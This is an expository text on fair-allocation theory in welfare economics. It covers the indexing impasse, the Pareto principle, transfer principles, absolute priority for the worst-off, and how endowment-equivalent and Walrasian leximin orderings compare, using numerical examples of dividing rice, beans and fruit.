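Rawls needed an index of primary goods to identify the least advantaged group, and he hoped that weighting the goods would be fairly easy. Better-off groups would usually have more of each good, so only the goods of the least advantaged would need weights. He proposed setting these weights by asking which combinations of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. Sen suggested a more general method, the intersection approach, which ranks two people only when all the relevant sets of weights give the same ranking. A person with more of every good would then count as better off whatever the weights.

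An index that weights goods in the same way for everyone conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana values rice at 3 per kilo and beans at 1, Ben values them the other way round, and the index counts every kilo as one point. If Ana has 8 kilos of rice and Ben has 8 kilos of beans, they score 8 each. If Ana has 9 kilos of beans and Ben has 9 kilos of rice, they score 9 each. A planner who uses this index will prefer the second allocation, although both people value it at 9 and the first at 24. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, call this conflict the indexing impasse. They had already shown in *The indexing impasse* (1998) that Sen's approach does not resolve it unless everyone has the same preferences.

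The transfer principle combines two ideas, that people with more of everything are better off and that inequality between them should not grow. Someone could blame the conflict on the concern for equality. Fleurbaey ruled this out by studying the index alone, without any transfers or social ranking. His argument can be illustrated with four comparisons:

- Ana with 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans is better off than Ana with 3 and 7, by her own preferences.
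- Ana with 3 and 7 is better off than Ben with 2 and 6, because she has more of both.
- Ben with 2 and 6 is better off than Ben with 7 and 3, by his own preferences.
- Ben with 7 and 3 is better off than Ana with 6 and 2, because he has more of both.

Together these imply that Ana with 6 and 2 is better off than herself, so no index can satisfy all four. The planner must give up either respect for each person's preferences or the rule that having more of everything always means being better off.

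The rule can still hold for a limited set of bundles. Fleurbaey shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the set must be "thin", meaning that for any two bundles in it, one contains at least as much of every good as the other. The bundles along a fixed ray form such a set. A planner can say that someone with eight apples and eight oranges is better off than someone with seven of each, whatever their preferences. For all other bundles, she can use the fixed-ray index.

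Fleurbaey also proves that this compromise leads to the fairness approach. Suppose an index respects preferences, varies continuously, and applies the rule to a thin set of bundles. Suppose also that, for any person and any bundle, this set contains a bundle that the person finds exactly as good. Then the index must ignore utility numbers and use people's preferences about bundles they do not have.

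Fleurbaey finds that the same dilemma arises when we compare the menus people can choose from instead of their bundles. A larger menu gives a person more choice, but even a menu that is larger in every direction may offer too little of what she wants. This harms her less than a badly chosen bundle would, because she still has some choice, but she would do better with a menu that reflected her preferences.

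### Giving up the Pareto principle instead

Some economists keep the requirement to reduce inequalities between bundles and weaken the Pareto principle. Sprumont (2012), in *Resource egalitarianism with a dash of efficiency*, requires a ranking to favour reducing the inequality whenever one person's bundle contains more than another's. He replaces the Pareto principle with Consensus, which ranks one allocation above another if everyone judges every person's bundle, not only their own, to be better in the first. He shows that the two requirements are compatible and describes a family of rankings that satisfy both, using versions of leximin for several goods.

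Consensus does not apply in the example, so it avoids the contradiction. Ana and Ben each prefer their own starting bundle to their final one. But by Ana's preferences, Ben's final bundle is worth 54.6 points and his starting bundle only 8, so she does not think the start is better for everyone.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy had conjectured that weakening the Pareto principle would not help if the weaker version could still compare bundles when neither contains more of everything. Sprumont's result seems to refute this. Ana and Ben would both rather have 5 kilos of each food than 1 kilo of rice and 6 of beans, and Consensus can apply to such agreements even though neither bundle contains more of both foods.

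The drawback of this approach is that the planner may reject a change that both people want, because of Ana's opinion about Ben's food. That is hard to justify when people care only about their own bundles and equality of resources is supposed to let them judge what goods are worth to them. It is easier to justify where preferences are a poor guide. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give two examples. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, so planners cannot reliably tell what people would give up for it. In some poor countries a black market shows what poor people would accept for a kidney, but few would want this information to influence a judgement of social welfare. In both situations it may make sense to compare people by what they have, without using their preferences.

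### Three transfer principles that survive

A planner who keeps the Pareto principle must restrict the transfers she approves. Adler's book review, *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, describes three restrictions that avoid the conflict. Each keeps the conditions of the transfer principle and adds another condition.

**Equal-split transfer** applies only if, after the transfer, the giver still has more than an equal share of every good and the recipient still has less. It reflects the idea that everyone has a claim to an equal share. The planner needs no information about preferences to apply it, because anyone who wants more of everything will prefer the giver's bundle to an equal share and an equal share to the recipient's bundle. It cannot apply to both transfers between Ana and Ben for the same endowment, because Ana's gift requires an equal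 share to contain between 1 and 2 kilos of rice, while Ben's requires between 7 and 17.7. Its main weakness is that it does not apply between two people who are both below the equal share, however unequal they are.

**Transfer among equals** applies only when the giver and the recipient have the same preferences. Between such people, the one with more of everything is better off, and no exchange that leaves both indifferent can reverse this. Fleurbaey adds that the transfer reduces envy, because the recipient envies the giver and not the other way round. He considers the principle quite innocuous, and too weak to capture every concern about distribution. It never applies if no two people have exactly the same preferences. Combined with Pareto indifference and contour independence, however, it leads to a form of absolute priority for the worse-off.

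**Nested-contour transfer** applies only if the recipient's indifference curve lies entirely below the giver's after the transfer. The recipient then prefers every bundle on the giver's curve to her own, and the giver prefers his own bundle to every bundle on the recipient's curve. Even if their preferences differ, replacing each person's bundle with one they consider equally good can never give the recipient more of everything than the giver. The principle includes transfer among equals as a special case, because the curves of two people with the same preferences never cross. It does not apply when the curves cross, which is more likely the more people disagree about what is valuable. Ana's and Ben's curves cross after each gift, so the principle applies to neither gift.

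Nested-contour and equal-split transfer can justify different gifts. Suppose Ann, who finds one apple as good as two oranges, has 10 of each fruit. Bob, who values both fruits equally, has 5 of each, and there is no other fruit. If Ann gives Bob one of each, both principles justify the gift. Her new bundle is as good to her as 13½ apples or 27 oranges, and his is as good to him as 12 of either fruit, so his curve lies below hers. If she instead gives him two of each, she still has more of both, but the curves cross because her bundle is as good to her as 12 apples and his is as good to him as 14. Only equal-split transfer justifies this gift, since Ann's 8 of each is still above an equal share of 7½ and Bob's 7 is still below it. If a third person also had 30 of each fruit, an equal share would be 15 of each, which is more than Ann has. Equal-split transfer would then justify neither gift,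 while nested-contour transfer would still justify the smaller one.

A planner can accept all three principles along with the Pareto principle if she measures each bundle by the fraction of the endowment that its owner finds equally good, and then ranks allocations by leximin. After any of these transfers, the recipient's figure is higher than before but still lower than the giver's, so leximin ranks the new allocation above the old one.

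Nested indifference curves can also provide a partial ranking without a reference basket. Cato and Fleurbaey (2023), in *Fair social quasi-orderings*, rank one allocation at least as high as another if, for each person in the first, the second contains someone whose indifference curve is nowhere above that person's. They derive this criterion from contour independence, a Pareto condition and equity between people with the same preferences. A planner who compares the lowest equal-parts figures will agree with every such ranking, whatever reference basket she uses.

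However, it leaves many pairs unranked, including the merchant's two packings. In the packing that favours Ann, the lower curve is Bob's, which runs from 10 apples to 10 oranges. In the packing that favours Bob, the lower curve is Ann's, which runs from 9 apples to 18 oranges. These two curves cross, so the planner needs a reference basket or some other index to choose between the packings.

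## Deciding how much priority the worst-off receive

A planner who has chosen an index still has to combine people's figures. Adding them, which produced a tie between the merchant's two packings, gives the worse-off person no priority. Leximin, which put the packing that favours Bob first, gives absolute priority, so no gain to a better-off person can make up for a loss to a worse-off one. Other rules give finite priority. For example, if the planner adds the square roots of the figures, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with a lower figure, but a large enough gain to a better-off person can still outweigh a small loss to a worse-off one.

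Finite priority seems the natural middle position, and its philosophical defenders call it prioritarianism. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the view is not well defined without information about differences in well-being. An index built from ordinal preferences might seem to provide a substitute, since its figures can be subtracted and averaged, but Fleurbaey and Maniquet showed that using it this way conflicts with some apparently mild conditions.

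### From mild equality to absolute priority

Chapter 3 of *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* assumes Pareto indifference, contour independence and transfer among equals. Under transfer among equals, a gift from one person to another who has the same preferences and less of every good is acceptable if the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. Theorem 3.1 shows that the three conditions together imply priority among equals, which covers the same pairs of people but doesn't require the gain to equal the loss. However much the richer person loses and however little the poorer person gains, the new allocation is at least as good as the old one, as long as the poorer person still has less of every good.

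This is surprising because transfer among equals requires so little. If money were the only good, a planner who judged transfers by the sum of the square roots of people's incomes would approve every balanced transfer but still reject very wasteful ones. The result depends on having several goods and respecting people's preferences about them.

Fleurbaey proved a closely related result in *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, using weak Pareto and a condition about rescaling instead of Pareto indifference. To illustrate his method, suppose Eva and Finn both find one apple as good as one orange. Eva has 10 of each fruit and Finn has 2 of each. The planner is considering a change that would leave Eva with 5 of each and Finn with 2.2 of each, so Eva would lose ten fruits and Finn would gain 0.4.

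By contour independence, the ranking depends on only four indifference curves: Eva's for 20 and 10 fruits, and Finn's for 4 and 4.4. The planner can therefore redraw the others without changing the ranking. She imagines that Eva and Finn have the same new preferences, which keep these four curves but add one between Eva's two. The added curve is a straight line from just under 20 oranges, close to Eva's upper curve, to just over 10 apples, close to her lower one.

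| Step | Eva's apples and oranges | Finn's apples and oranges | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 and 10 | 2 and 2 | |
| Both get equally good bundles | 0.3 and 19.7 | 0 and 4 | Pareto indifference |
| Eva gives 0.1 of each fruit | 0.2 and 19.6 | 0.1 and 4.1 | Transfer among equals |
| Both get equally good bundles | 9.9 and 0.3 | 4.2 and 0 | Pareto indifference |
| Eva gives 0.1 of each fruit | 9.8 and 0.2 | 4.3 and 0.1 | Transfer among equals |
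| Both get equally good bundles | 5 and 5 | 2.2 and 2.2 | Pareto indifference |

Each row is at least as good as the one above it, so the last row is at least as good as the first. By contour independence, this must also hold for Eva's and Finn's real preferences. Eva loses 10 fruits in total, but she gives Finn only 0.4 of them. The other 9.6 are lost between the two gifts, when Eva exchanges 19.8 fruits for 10.2 that she finds equally good under the imagined preferences. With smaller gifts and a line closer to both curves, the planner can make Finn's gain arbitrarily small. If the shapes of Eva's two curves leave no room for such a line, Fleurbaey's proof inserts an intermediate level and repeats the argument.

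The theorem also shows a drawback of finite priority. A planner who adds the square roots of the equal-parts figures respects Pareto indifference and contour independence, so she must sometimes violate transfer among equals. If Eva and Finn really had the imagined preferences, the planner would reject the first gift, a tenth of an apple and a tenth of an orange from Eva to Finn, even though Finn has the same tastes as Eva and less of both fruits. The gift lowers Eva's figure from 10 to about 6.7 and raises Finn's from 2 to 2.1, so the sum of the square roots falls from about 4.6 to 4.0.

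### A second route through people who are unaffected

One might blame contour independence, so Theorem 3.2 replaces it with separability, which requires that the ranking of two allocations not depend on the bundles or preferences of people the choice does not affect. If a local tax changes nothing for people abroad, the planner does not need to know how rich they are or what they like. Adler considers separability harder to contest than contour independence.

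The theorem combines separability with Pareto indifference and nested-contour transfer, which approves a balanced gift if the recipient's indifference curve still lies entirely below the giver's afterwards. Together they again imply that the gift does not have to balance. The planner may now use everyone's complete preferences, but she has to accept a stronger transfer principle, one that also covers people whose preferences differ.

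An unaffected third person can replace the imagined curve. Suppose Gita has 6 fruits, more than one of Eva and Finn and fewer than the other. By separability, the planner may imagine any preferences for her. When Eva and Gita both hold almost only oranges, Eva gives Gita one fruit's worth, mostly orange. Gita then has 7 fruits, and the planner imagines that she finds 6.04 fruits, nearly all apples, equally good. She swaps her 7 fruits for that bundle and gives 0.04 fruits to Finn, which leaves her as well off as she was at first. After ten rounds, Eva has lost ten fruits, Finn has gained 0.4, and Gita is unaffected.

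### What absolute priority permits

Suppose a thousand people have the same preferences. One has 5 apples and 5 oranges, and the other 999 have 50 of each. A reform would leave the worst-off person with 5.01 of each and everyone else with 5.02. The worst-off person would gain 0.01 of each fruit, while the others together would lose almost 45,000 of each. A planner who accepts the conditions of Theorem 3.1 must rank the reform at least as high as the status quo, because she can apply the theorem to the 999 people one at a time. Leximin ranks the reform strictly higher.

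Fleurbaey's paper extends the argument to people with different preferences, if the worst-off person's curve after the reform lies below everyone else's. Because her curve does not cross theirs, contour independence lets the planner treat each pair in turn as if both people had the same preferences.

If the indifference curves cross, the planner needs an index to decide who is worse off. In *Universal Social Orderings*, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2009) studied rankings that compare populations of any size, including a single person. Ranking one-person populations provides such an index, because it determines whether Ann with her bundle is better off than Bob with his. They assumed that this index respects each person's preferences, varies continuously with her bundle and depends only on her indifference curve through that bundle.

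Suppose the ranking must also satisfy transfer among equals, a form of separability and a condition about population size. The last requires the ranking to stay the same if every person in a population is copied an equal number of times. This makes sense when comparing countries, since China is not better off than Luxembourg merely because it is larger. The only rankings that meet all these conditions apply leximin to the index, so the planner can still choose the index but not how much priority the worst-off receive. Another condition, that it must always be possible to add someone without changing how good the situation is, also leads to leximin for populations of equal size.

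### Approving fewer transfers

Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, keep the priority of the worst-off finite by weakening the transfer principle. They measure a person's well-being by her money metric, which is the least she would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, on a bundle as good as her own. Economists routinely use money metrics to evaluate reforms, but Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson pointed out in 1988 that when one person gives goods to another, the giver's money metric can fall by a very different amount than the recipient's rises.

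For example, if every fruit costs one token, Eva's first gift lowers her figure from 20 to just over 10 under the imagined preferences, but raises Finn's only from 4 to 4.2. With other preferences, the gap between her loss and his gain could be even larger, so no rule that gives the worst-off only finite priority approves every such gift. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that economists should not base judgements of social welfare on money metrics. Fleurbaey and Maniquet instead concluded that the problem supports rules that give the worst-off absolute priority.

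Bosmans and his co-authors reject the premise, shared by both sides, that every balanced gift from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement. Before Eva's gift, she and Finn would both exchange fruit one for one, so neither could gain from trade. Afterwards, Eva would give almost two oranges for an apple, and Finn would give up an apple for one orange. The gift makes the division more equal but less efficient. A planner who insists on approving it has already put equality ahead of efficiency, so it is unsurprising that she ends up giving the worst-off absolute priority.

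Their own principle covers only gifts that preserve efficiency. A gift qualifies if it changes neither the total stock of goods nor the smallest stocks that would be enough to keep everyone as well off as they are. All the standard measures of inefficiency depend on the distance between the two, so none of them registers a loss. Bosmans and colleagues combine this principle with four others:

- Swapping the bundles of two people with the same preferences does not matter.
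- Small changes in bundles do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- More for someone and less for nobody is an improvement.
- The planner ranks allocations by an index that compares each person's indifference curve with a common series of nested reference sets.

They prove that the index must then be a money metric. The planner may combine people's figures by any continuous rule that treats people alike, rises with each figure, and never falls when an amount moves from a higher figure to a lower one without reversing their order. Such rules include the sum, the sum of square roots, and rules arbitrarily close to leximin.

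A drawback is that the planner must refuse some gifts such as Eva's. The appeal to efficiency does not explain all of these refusals. Suppose an apple costs two tokens and an orange costs one. Eva's first gift then costs her almost nothing in money, while her second, which removes the remaining gains from trade, halves her figure from 20 to 10. A planner who adds square roots would now approve the first gift and refuse the second, although only the first makes the division less efficient. The reference prices therefore also affect which gifts the planner refuses.

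Another restriction appears in 2014 work by Fleurbaey and co-authors, which Piacquadio contrasts with his own approach in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism* (2016). It allows transfers only between people who share the same homothetic preferences, where all indifference curves are scaled copies of one another. The line in Eva's example is not a scaled copy of her other curves, so the proof fails. But when two people share non-homothetic preferences, the planner may favour a transfer from the worse-off person to the better-off one.

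### Using the whole of people's preferences

Piacquadio approves transfers between people with the same preferences even if those preferences are not homothetic, and gives up contour independence instead. He also uses a weaker separability condition, under which an unaffected person's preferences may influence the ranking but her bundle must not. Two other conditions prevent the ranking from favouring particular people. One requires that any bundle given to one person, when nobody else has anything, can be matched by some bundle given to any other person instead. The other rules out always preferring to give a smaller bundle to somebody else. With weak Pareto and continuity, these conditions imply that the planner must add up measures of well-being, which she constructs in three steps.

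First, the planner chooses a series of ever larger opportunity sets, such as everything a person could buy with a given amount of wealth at fixed prices. Each person's initial score is the size of the set from which their best choice would be as good to them as their actual bundle. Second, she adjusts everyone's score with the mildest common function that ensures a mixture of two bundles never scores less than the corresponding average of their scores. A balanced transfer between people with the same preferences then cannot lower the total. Third, she can apply another function that gives as much extra weight as she likes to people with lower scores.

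Piacquadio gives an example with two workers, here called Ida and Jon, who can each produce 27 units of output by working all the time. Ida cares more about consumption and Jon more about leisure. If a standard textbook formula is used for their utilities, the sum is highest when Jon works all the time and consumes nothing, while Ida gets all the output and has two-thirds of her time free. Merely measuring consumption in dollars instead of thousands of dollars increases Ida's weight relative to Jon's tenfold.

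In Piacquadio's approach, the planner can measure Ida and Jon by their wealth, pricing a unit of output at 1 and a person's whole time at 27. If she gives no extra weight to lower wealth, she is indifferent between all efficient divisions in which both have some consumption and some leisure. As the extra weight becomes extreme, she favours equal wealth of 27, where Ida has 18 units of output and a third of her time free, and Jon has 9 units and two-thirds of his time free.

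The adjustment in the second step is necessary because a person's free time cannot exceed their total time. Jon would reach that limit at a wealth of 40.5, and Ida at 81. Beyond that limit, a simple sum of wealth figures can favour transfers from poorer to richer people with the same preferences. The adjustment therefore has to start at 40.5 to cover people like Jon, though it could start at 81 if everyone were like Ida.

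This has an awkward consequence. Suppose two people like Ida have wealth of 50 and 70 in a society made up only of people like them. A planner who adds no extra weight for lower figures would be indifferent to moving wealth between the two. If people like Jon joined, she would prefer to equalise their wealth, although nothing about the first two had changed. The approach also requires knowing indifference curves far from anyone's actual bundle, which Piacquadio expects economists can estimate from observed behaviour. It works only for preferences that some concave function can represent, although such preferences can approximate others.

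### Measuring well-being instead

Adler rejects contour independence for a different reason. Suppose we could measure well-being precisely enough to say that one situation is twice as good for a person as another. The ratio between Eva's well-being on her upper curve and on her lower one might then depend on all her preferences, including the curves in between. Contour independence would require this ratio to stay the same whatever those preferences are, which Adler calls "a very strong and unwarranted demand". In the proof, the planner redraws the curves between Eva's two situations and assumes that this makes no moral difference. That assumption is reasonable if the planner has no information beyond the curves, but less so if redrawing them could change how much Eva loses.

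With such a measure, the planner could apply a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's well-being and add the results. The function's shape determines how much priority worse-off people receive. The sum satisfies the Pareto conditions and separability, so Theorem 3.2 implies that it violates nested-contour transfer. Balanced transfers of well-being raise the sum, but not all balanced transfers of goods do. This gives up part of the aim of equalizing resources, but it is hardly a sacrifice for someone who thinks that well-being is what matters.

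Adler has proposed a way to construct comparable utilities, but he concedes that neither his method nor any other is well established. Fleurbaey and Maniquet similarly write that utility functions yielding a finite preference for equality in resources are so hard to construct, and require so much information, that absolute priority is the only simple approach.

### Who counts as worst off

Fleurbaey and Maniquet deny that absolute priority is "only for radicals". Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, but the index determines who that person is. They argue that the approach can therefore accommodate many views, including free-market libertarianism. For instance, an index could compare what people have with what they would have earned in an untaxed market. A rich person who pays high taxes might then count as worst off, and leximin would favour cutting her taxes.

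This reply shows that absolute priority does not commit the planner to redistributing from rich to poor, but it does not answer the objection about the size of gains and losses. In the example with a thousand people, a hundredth of each fruit for one person outweighed almost 45,000 of each for the others. Under the libertarian index, a tiny tax cut for the person who counts as worst off could justify losses as large as those for everyone else.

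## Choosing the index that compares people's shares

The literature on dividing goods mainly uses two indices to identify the worst-off. Both express a person's bundle as a fraction of the endowment Ω. The first is the smallest fraction of Ω she would accept in exchange for her bundle if she had to consume that fraction without trading. The second is the smallest fraction she would accept if she could first trade it at market-like prices.

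### Two formulas and an example

Person i's endowment-equivalent index is the number λᵢ for which she is indifferent between her bundle zᵢ and λᵢΩ. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* applies leximin to these numbers, which gives the ordering called endowment-equivalent leximin.

The egalitarian Walrasian ordering, named after the economist Léon Walras, also needs prices. For any list of prices p, let eᵢ(zᵢ, p) be the least that person i would have to spend on a bundle at least as good to her as zᵢ, divided by the value of Ω at the same prices. The score of an allocation z is

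score(z) = max over p of [ min over i of eᵢ(zᵢ, p) ]

and allocations with higher scores rank higher. At each list of prices, the planner finds the person with the lowest figure. She then chooses the prices that make this lowest figure as high as possible, so the prices usually differ between allocations. Fleurbaey points out that reversing the two operations, so that the planner first takes each person's highest figure over all prices and then the lowest of these, gives the lowest endowment-equivalent index. That index values each person at the prices that maximise her own figure, whereas the Walrasian ordering must use the same prices for everyone.

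Suppose Ana and Ben share 10 kilos of rice and 10 kilos of beans. Ben still finds a kilo of beans as good as three of rice, so he ranks bundles by x + 3y, where x is rice and y is beans. Ana now likes to eat both foods and ranks bundles by √(xy). These formulas give the whole endowment a value of 10 for Ana and 40 for Ben, so their indices are √(xy)/10 and (x + 3y)/40.

| Division | Ana's rice and beans | Ben's rice and beans | Ana's index | Ben's index | Walrasian score |
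|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Market with equal budgets | 10 and 3.33 | 0 and 6.67 | 0.577 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent | 9.28 and 3.09 | 0.72 and 6.91 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.495 |

In the market division, rice costs 1 per kilo, beans cost 3, and each person has a budget of 20. Ana spends half of hers on each food. Ben does not mind which food he buys at these prices, so he takes the beans that remain.

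Endowment-equivalent leximin ranks the egalitarian-equivalent division first because its lowest index, 0.536, is the highest of the three. The lowest index is 0.5 in both other divisions, and leximin ranks the market division second because Ana's index is higher there.

The Walrasian ordering ranks the market division first. At prices of 1 and 3, Ana and Ben would each have to spend 20, half the value of Ω, to be as well off as they are in that division. Any other prices would lower Ben's fraction. In the egalitarian-equivalent division, Ben's fraction at the same prices is 0.536, but Ana's is only 0.464. If beans cost 2.25 instead of 3, both fractions are 0.495, and no other prices give a higher minimum. The best prices for the equal split are also 1 and 2.25, but both fractions are then only 0.46.

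An equal split between two people scores less than half because it leaves gains from trade unused. If eight people like Ana and five like Ben each had 5 kilos of both foods, they would hold 65 kilos of each. The planner could keep them all as well off with only 60 kilos of each, by giving each person like Ana 7.5 kilos of rice and 3.33 of beans, and each person like Ben 6.67 kilos of beans. That averages about 4.6 kilos of each food per person, or 0.46 of Ω, and no other mix of the two types would allow a larger saving per person.

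### The principles that separate them

Both orderings satisfy weak Pareto, transfer among equals and contour independence. They also satisfy scale independence, which means that scaling everyone's bundles and preferences by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, and replication independence, which means that copying the whole economy doesn't change it.

To separate the orderings, Fleurbaey returned to the condition that an allocation is at least as good as another if every bundle in it contains more of each good than the other's average bundle. He proved that two ways of restricting this condition, each compatible with the Pareto principle, lead to the two orderings:

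- The planner applies the condition only if the first allocation is an equal split of Ω and someone in the second has no more of any good than anyone else has. With weak Pareto, transfer among equals, contour independence and scale independence, this means that an allocation with a higher lowest endowment-equivalent index must always rank higher.
- The planner applies it only if the first allocation is efficient and everyone in it has at least an equal share of Ω, or of some smaller stock in the same proportions, that exceeds the second allocation's average. With the same four conditions and replication independence, an allocation with a higher Walrasian score must always rank higher.

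The theorems do not determine how to break ties, so the first one is compatible with leximin.

The first restriction and the Walrasian ordering disagree about a division that gives Ana 5.9 kilos of rice and 4.95 of beans, and Ben 4 kilos of rice and 4.9 of beans. Ben has less of both foods than Ana, and the average is below the 5 kilos of each that both would get from an equal split. The first restriction requires the equal split to rank at least as high. The Walrasian ordering ranks it lower, with a score of 0.46 against 0.47, because the unequal division leaves fewer gains from trade unused. Under this ordering, moving from the equal split to the unequal division therefore counts as an improvement, even though it hurts Ben and wastes some of the food. Someone who wants equality of resources has good reason to object.

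The proof for the first restriction shows why the lowest index decides. Suppose that with two people, the lowest index is 0.5 in allocation A and 0.4 in allocation B, yet the planner ranks B at least as high as A. Everyone prefers A to an allocation that gives each person 0.49 of Ω, so B must also rank above that allocation. Now suppose B improves for both people, so that the poorer one has 0.41 of Ω and the richer one has much more. The other conditions imply absolute priority, so the planner must approve cutting the richer person to 0.495 to raise the poorer one to 0.42. The resulting allocation should therefore rank above 0.49 each. But its average is about 0.46, and after rescaling, 0.49 each is an equal split of Ω, so the restricted condition requires the opposite ranking.

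Tadenuma (2002), in *Egalitarian-Equivalence and the Pareto Principle for Social Preferences*, reached the same ordering with a shorter argument. His rule applies the Pareto principle first and, where that does not decide, ranks an egalitarian-equivalent allocation above one that is not. If any reference bundle is allowed, this rule can produce a cycle, as he shows with four ways of dividing 28 units of each of two goods. If all reference bundles must lie on one fixed ray, the cycle disappears. The only suitably consistent rankings that satisfy the rule are then the ranking by the lowest index along that ray and refinements of it that break its ties.

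Tadenuma's rule already assumes a strong form of equality. It ranks 0.45 of Ω for each of two people above 0.44 for one and 0.9 for the other, although the second person loses half her share. Fleurbaey's conditions assume less about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which makes his derivation more persuasive.

Fleurbaey separately defended the endowment-equivalent approach in *The Pazner-Schmeidler social ordering* (2005). Tadenuma reports that, in a 2001 version, Fleurbaey derived the ordering from transitivity, weak Pareto and an equity condition for allocations in which everyone's bundle is proportional to Ω. The condition favours changes that give everyone at the bottom a larger bundle and everyone at the top a smaller one, provided the same people remain at the bottom and the top and nobody else's bundle changes.

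In these allocations, everyone agrees which bundles are larger and better, so the planner can identify the worst-off without knowing anyone's tastes. Weak Pareto then extends the ranking to other allocations, because each person is indifferent between any given bundle and some bundle on the ray. However, the condition allows the gains to the worse-off to be much smaller than the losses to the better-off, so it also gives the worse-off absolute priority.

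### When people do not like mixtures

So far, everyone has had convex preferences, meaning they don't dislike mixtures of bundles. Someone who enjoys coffee and orange juice, but not a blend of them, has non-convex preferences.

When preferences are non-convex, there may be no prices at which everything sells, or no efficient allocation that is free of envy. There may not even be an efficient allocation in which nobody has less of everything than somebody else. The Walrasian ordering still ranks every allocation, but its rankings can be poorly justified because its score treats mixtures of bundles as if people liked them, including mixtures that contain more of a good than exists.

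Suppose Kim and Lee share 10 kilos of each food, and both find a kilo of beans as good as two of rice. They differ only in how they value more than 10 kilos of rice, which neither could receive. Lee finds 5 kilos of each food as good as 15 kilos of rice, but Kim finds it as good as 10.1 kilos. Kim finds 5⅓ kilos of each as good as 14 kilos of rice.

Kim's unusual taste reduces the Walrasian score of the equal split from 0.5 to 0.43. If the planner takes a third of a kilo of each food from Lee and gives it to Kim, the score rises to 0.47. Lee therefore loses food because of Kim's preferences over quantities of rice that do not exist. Fleurbaey gives a similar example with a much larger inequality. He notes that the planner could ignore the parts of the curves outside the feasible region, but similar problems can arise inside it.

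Under the endowment-equivalent ordering, the best division always leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split. Fleurbaey also showed that a very weak condition singles out this ordering when preferences may be non-convex. The condition combines his two restrictions, so it applies only when the equal split is efficient and the other allocation contains a worst bundle. Both orderings satisfy it when preferences are convex. Without convexity, any ranking that satisfies this condition, weak Pareto, transfer among equals, contour independence and scale independence must agree with every strict judgement based on the lowest endowment-equivalent index.

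Adler gives another reason to prefer endowment-equivalent leximin. It is fully separable, so unaffected people never influence the ranking. Leximin with the Walrasian index can violate separability because the planner chooses prices based on everyone's bundle.

### Fixed prices and money metrics

A planner who likes the Walrasian index but does not want to choose new prices for every allocation could fix one list of prices in advance. Each person's index value is then her money metric at those prices.

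Blackorby and Donaldson criticised the mismatch between givers' losses and recipients' gains. Because of this mismatch, the total of these figures can be higher when the distribution is more unequal, even if people have the same tastes.

Suppose Mia and Noah both value a bundle at its kilos of rice plus twice the square root of its kilos of beans. Both foods cost 1 per kilo, and they have 2 kilos of rice and no beans to share. If each gets a kilo of rice, each would be just as well off with a quarter of a kilo of beans, so both have a money metric of 0.25. If Mia gets both kilos, she would be just as well off with a kilo of beans, so her money metric is 1 and Noah's is 0.

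If we add the figures, giving Mia everything ranks higher, by 1 to 0.5. If we add their square roots, which gives some priority to the worse-off, the two only tie. If we compare the lowest figures, the equal division ranks higher. The criticism therefore counts more against sums of money metrics than against rankings based on the minimum.

The choice of prices is a problem even for a planner who uses the minimum. In the egalitarian-equivalent division between Ana and Ben, if beans cost three times as much as rice, Ana is worse off, with 0.464 to Ben's 0.536. If both foods cost the same, Ben is worse off, with 0.357 to Ana's 0.536. Cato and Fleurbaey consider using average prices, as economists do when they adjust incomes for differences in purchasing power between countries. They note that economists have several ways of averaging prices, so this does not settle the choice.

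Actual market prices may seem the natural solution. Murakami and Nagahisa (2021), in *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare*, show what using them involves. They start with an efficient allocation and prices at which nobody would want to trade further. Under some mild conditions, any two of the following imply the third:

- The allocation results from a market with equal budgets at those prices.
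- No feasible allocation ranks higher under leximin.
- The planner compares people in that allocation by the value of their bundles at those prices.

A planner who thinks the market division between Ana and Ben does the most for the worst-off must therefore compare them at market prices. She must then judge them equally well off under that division, although the endowment-equivalent index ranks Ana higher. This does not show that market prices are the right basis for comparison, since someone who rejects the comparison can also reject the market division.

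### Why the endowment should matter

The endowment-equivalent index does not need prices, but the planner still has to choose a reference basket. Suppose she used a basket with three kilos of rice to each kilo of beans. Ana and Ben would both find 10 kilos of rice and 3.33 of beans as good as what they get in the market division. In the egalitarian-equivalent division, Ana gets a smaller bundle with the same mix, 9.28 kilos of rice and 3.09 of beans. The planner would therefore prefer the market division, reversing the original ranking.

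With this basket, the planner would even approve taking half a kilo of each food from Ben and giving it to Ana when both start with 5 kilos of each. Ana counts as worse off by this measure at the start, even though the two bundles are identical. After the transfer, Ben counts as worse off, but his figure is higher than Ana's was before.

Using the proportions of Ω prevents this, because an equal split of Ω then gives everyone the same figure, whatever their preferences. This is a fairness reason for choosing the basket, and it is hard to find a similar reason for any other mix. Multiplying all the quantities in Ω by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

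But the ranking can change with things that seem irrelevant. Suppose a warehouse contains another 20 kilos of rice that nobody can ever reach. If the planner includes it, Ω becomes 30 kilos of rice and 10 of beans. She must then use the three-to-one basket and prefer the market division, although neither option contains any of the extra rice.

Adler objects that the description of what is feasible here helps define what is better, whereas the usual approach to rational choice is to decide what is better first and then pick the best feasible option. He also argues that not every division of Ω can be feasible. If they all were, a planner who accepts the Pareto principle would never choose an inefficient division, so she would have no reason to rank the inefficient ones. The ranking is useful only because other constraints, such as administrative costs or political resistance, limit her options.

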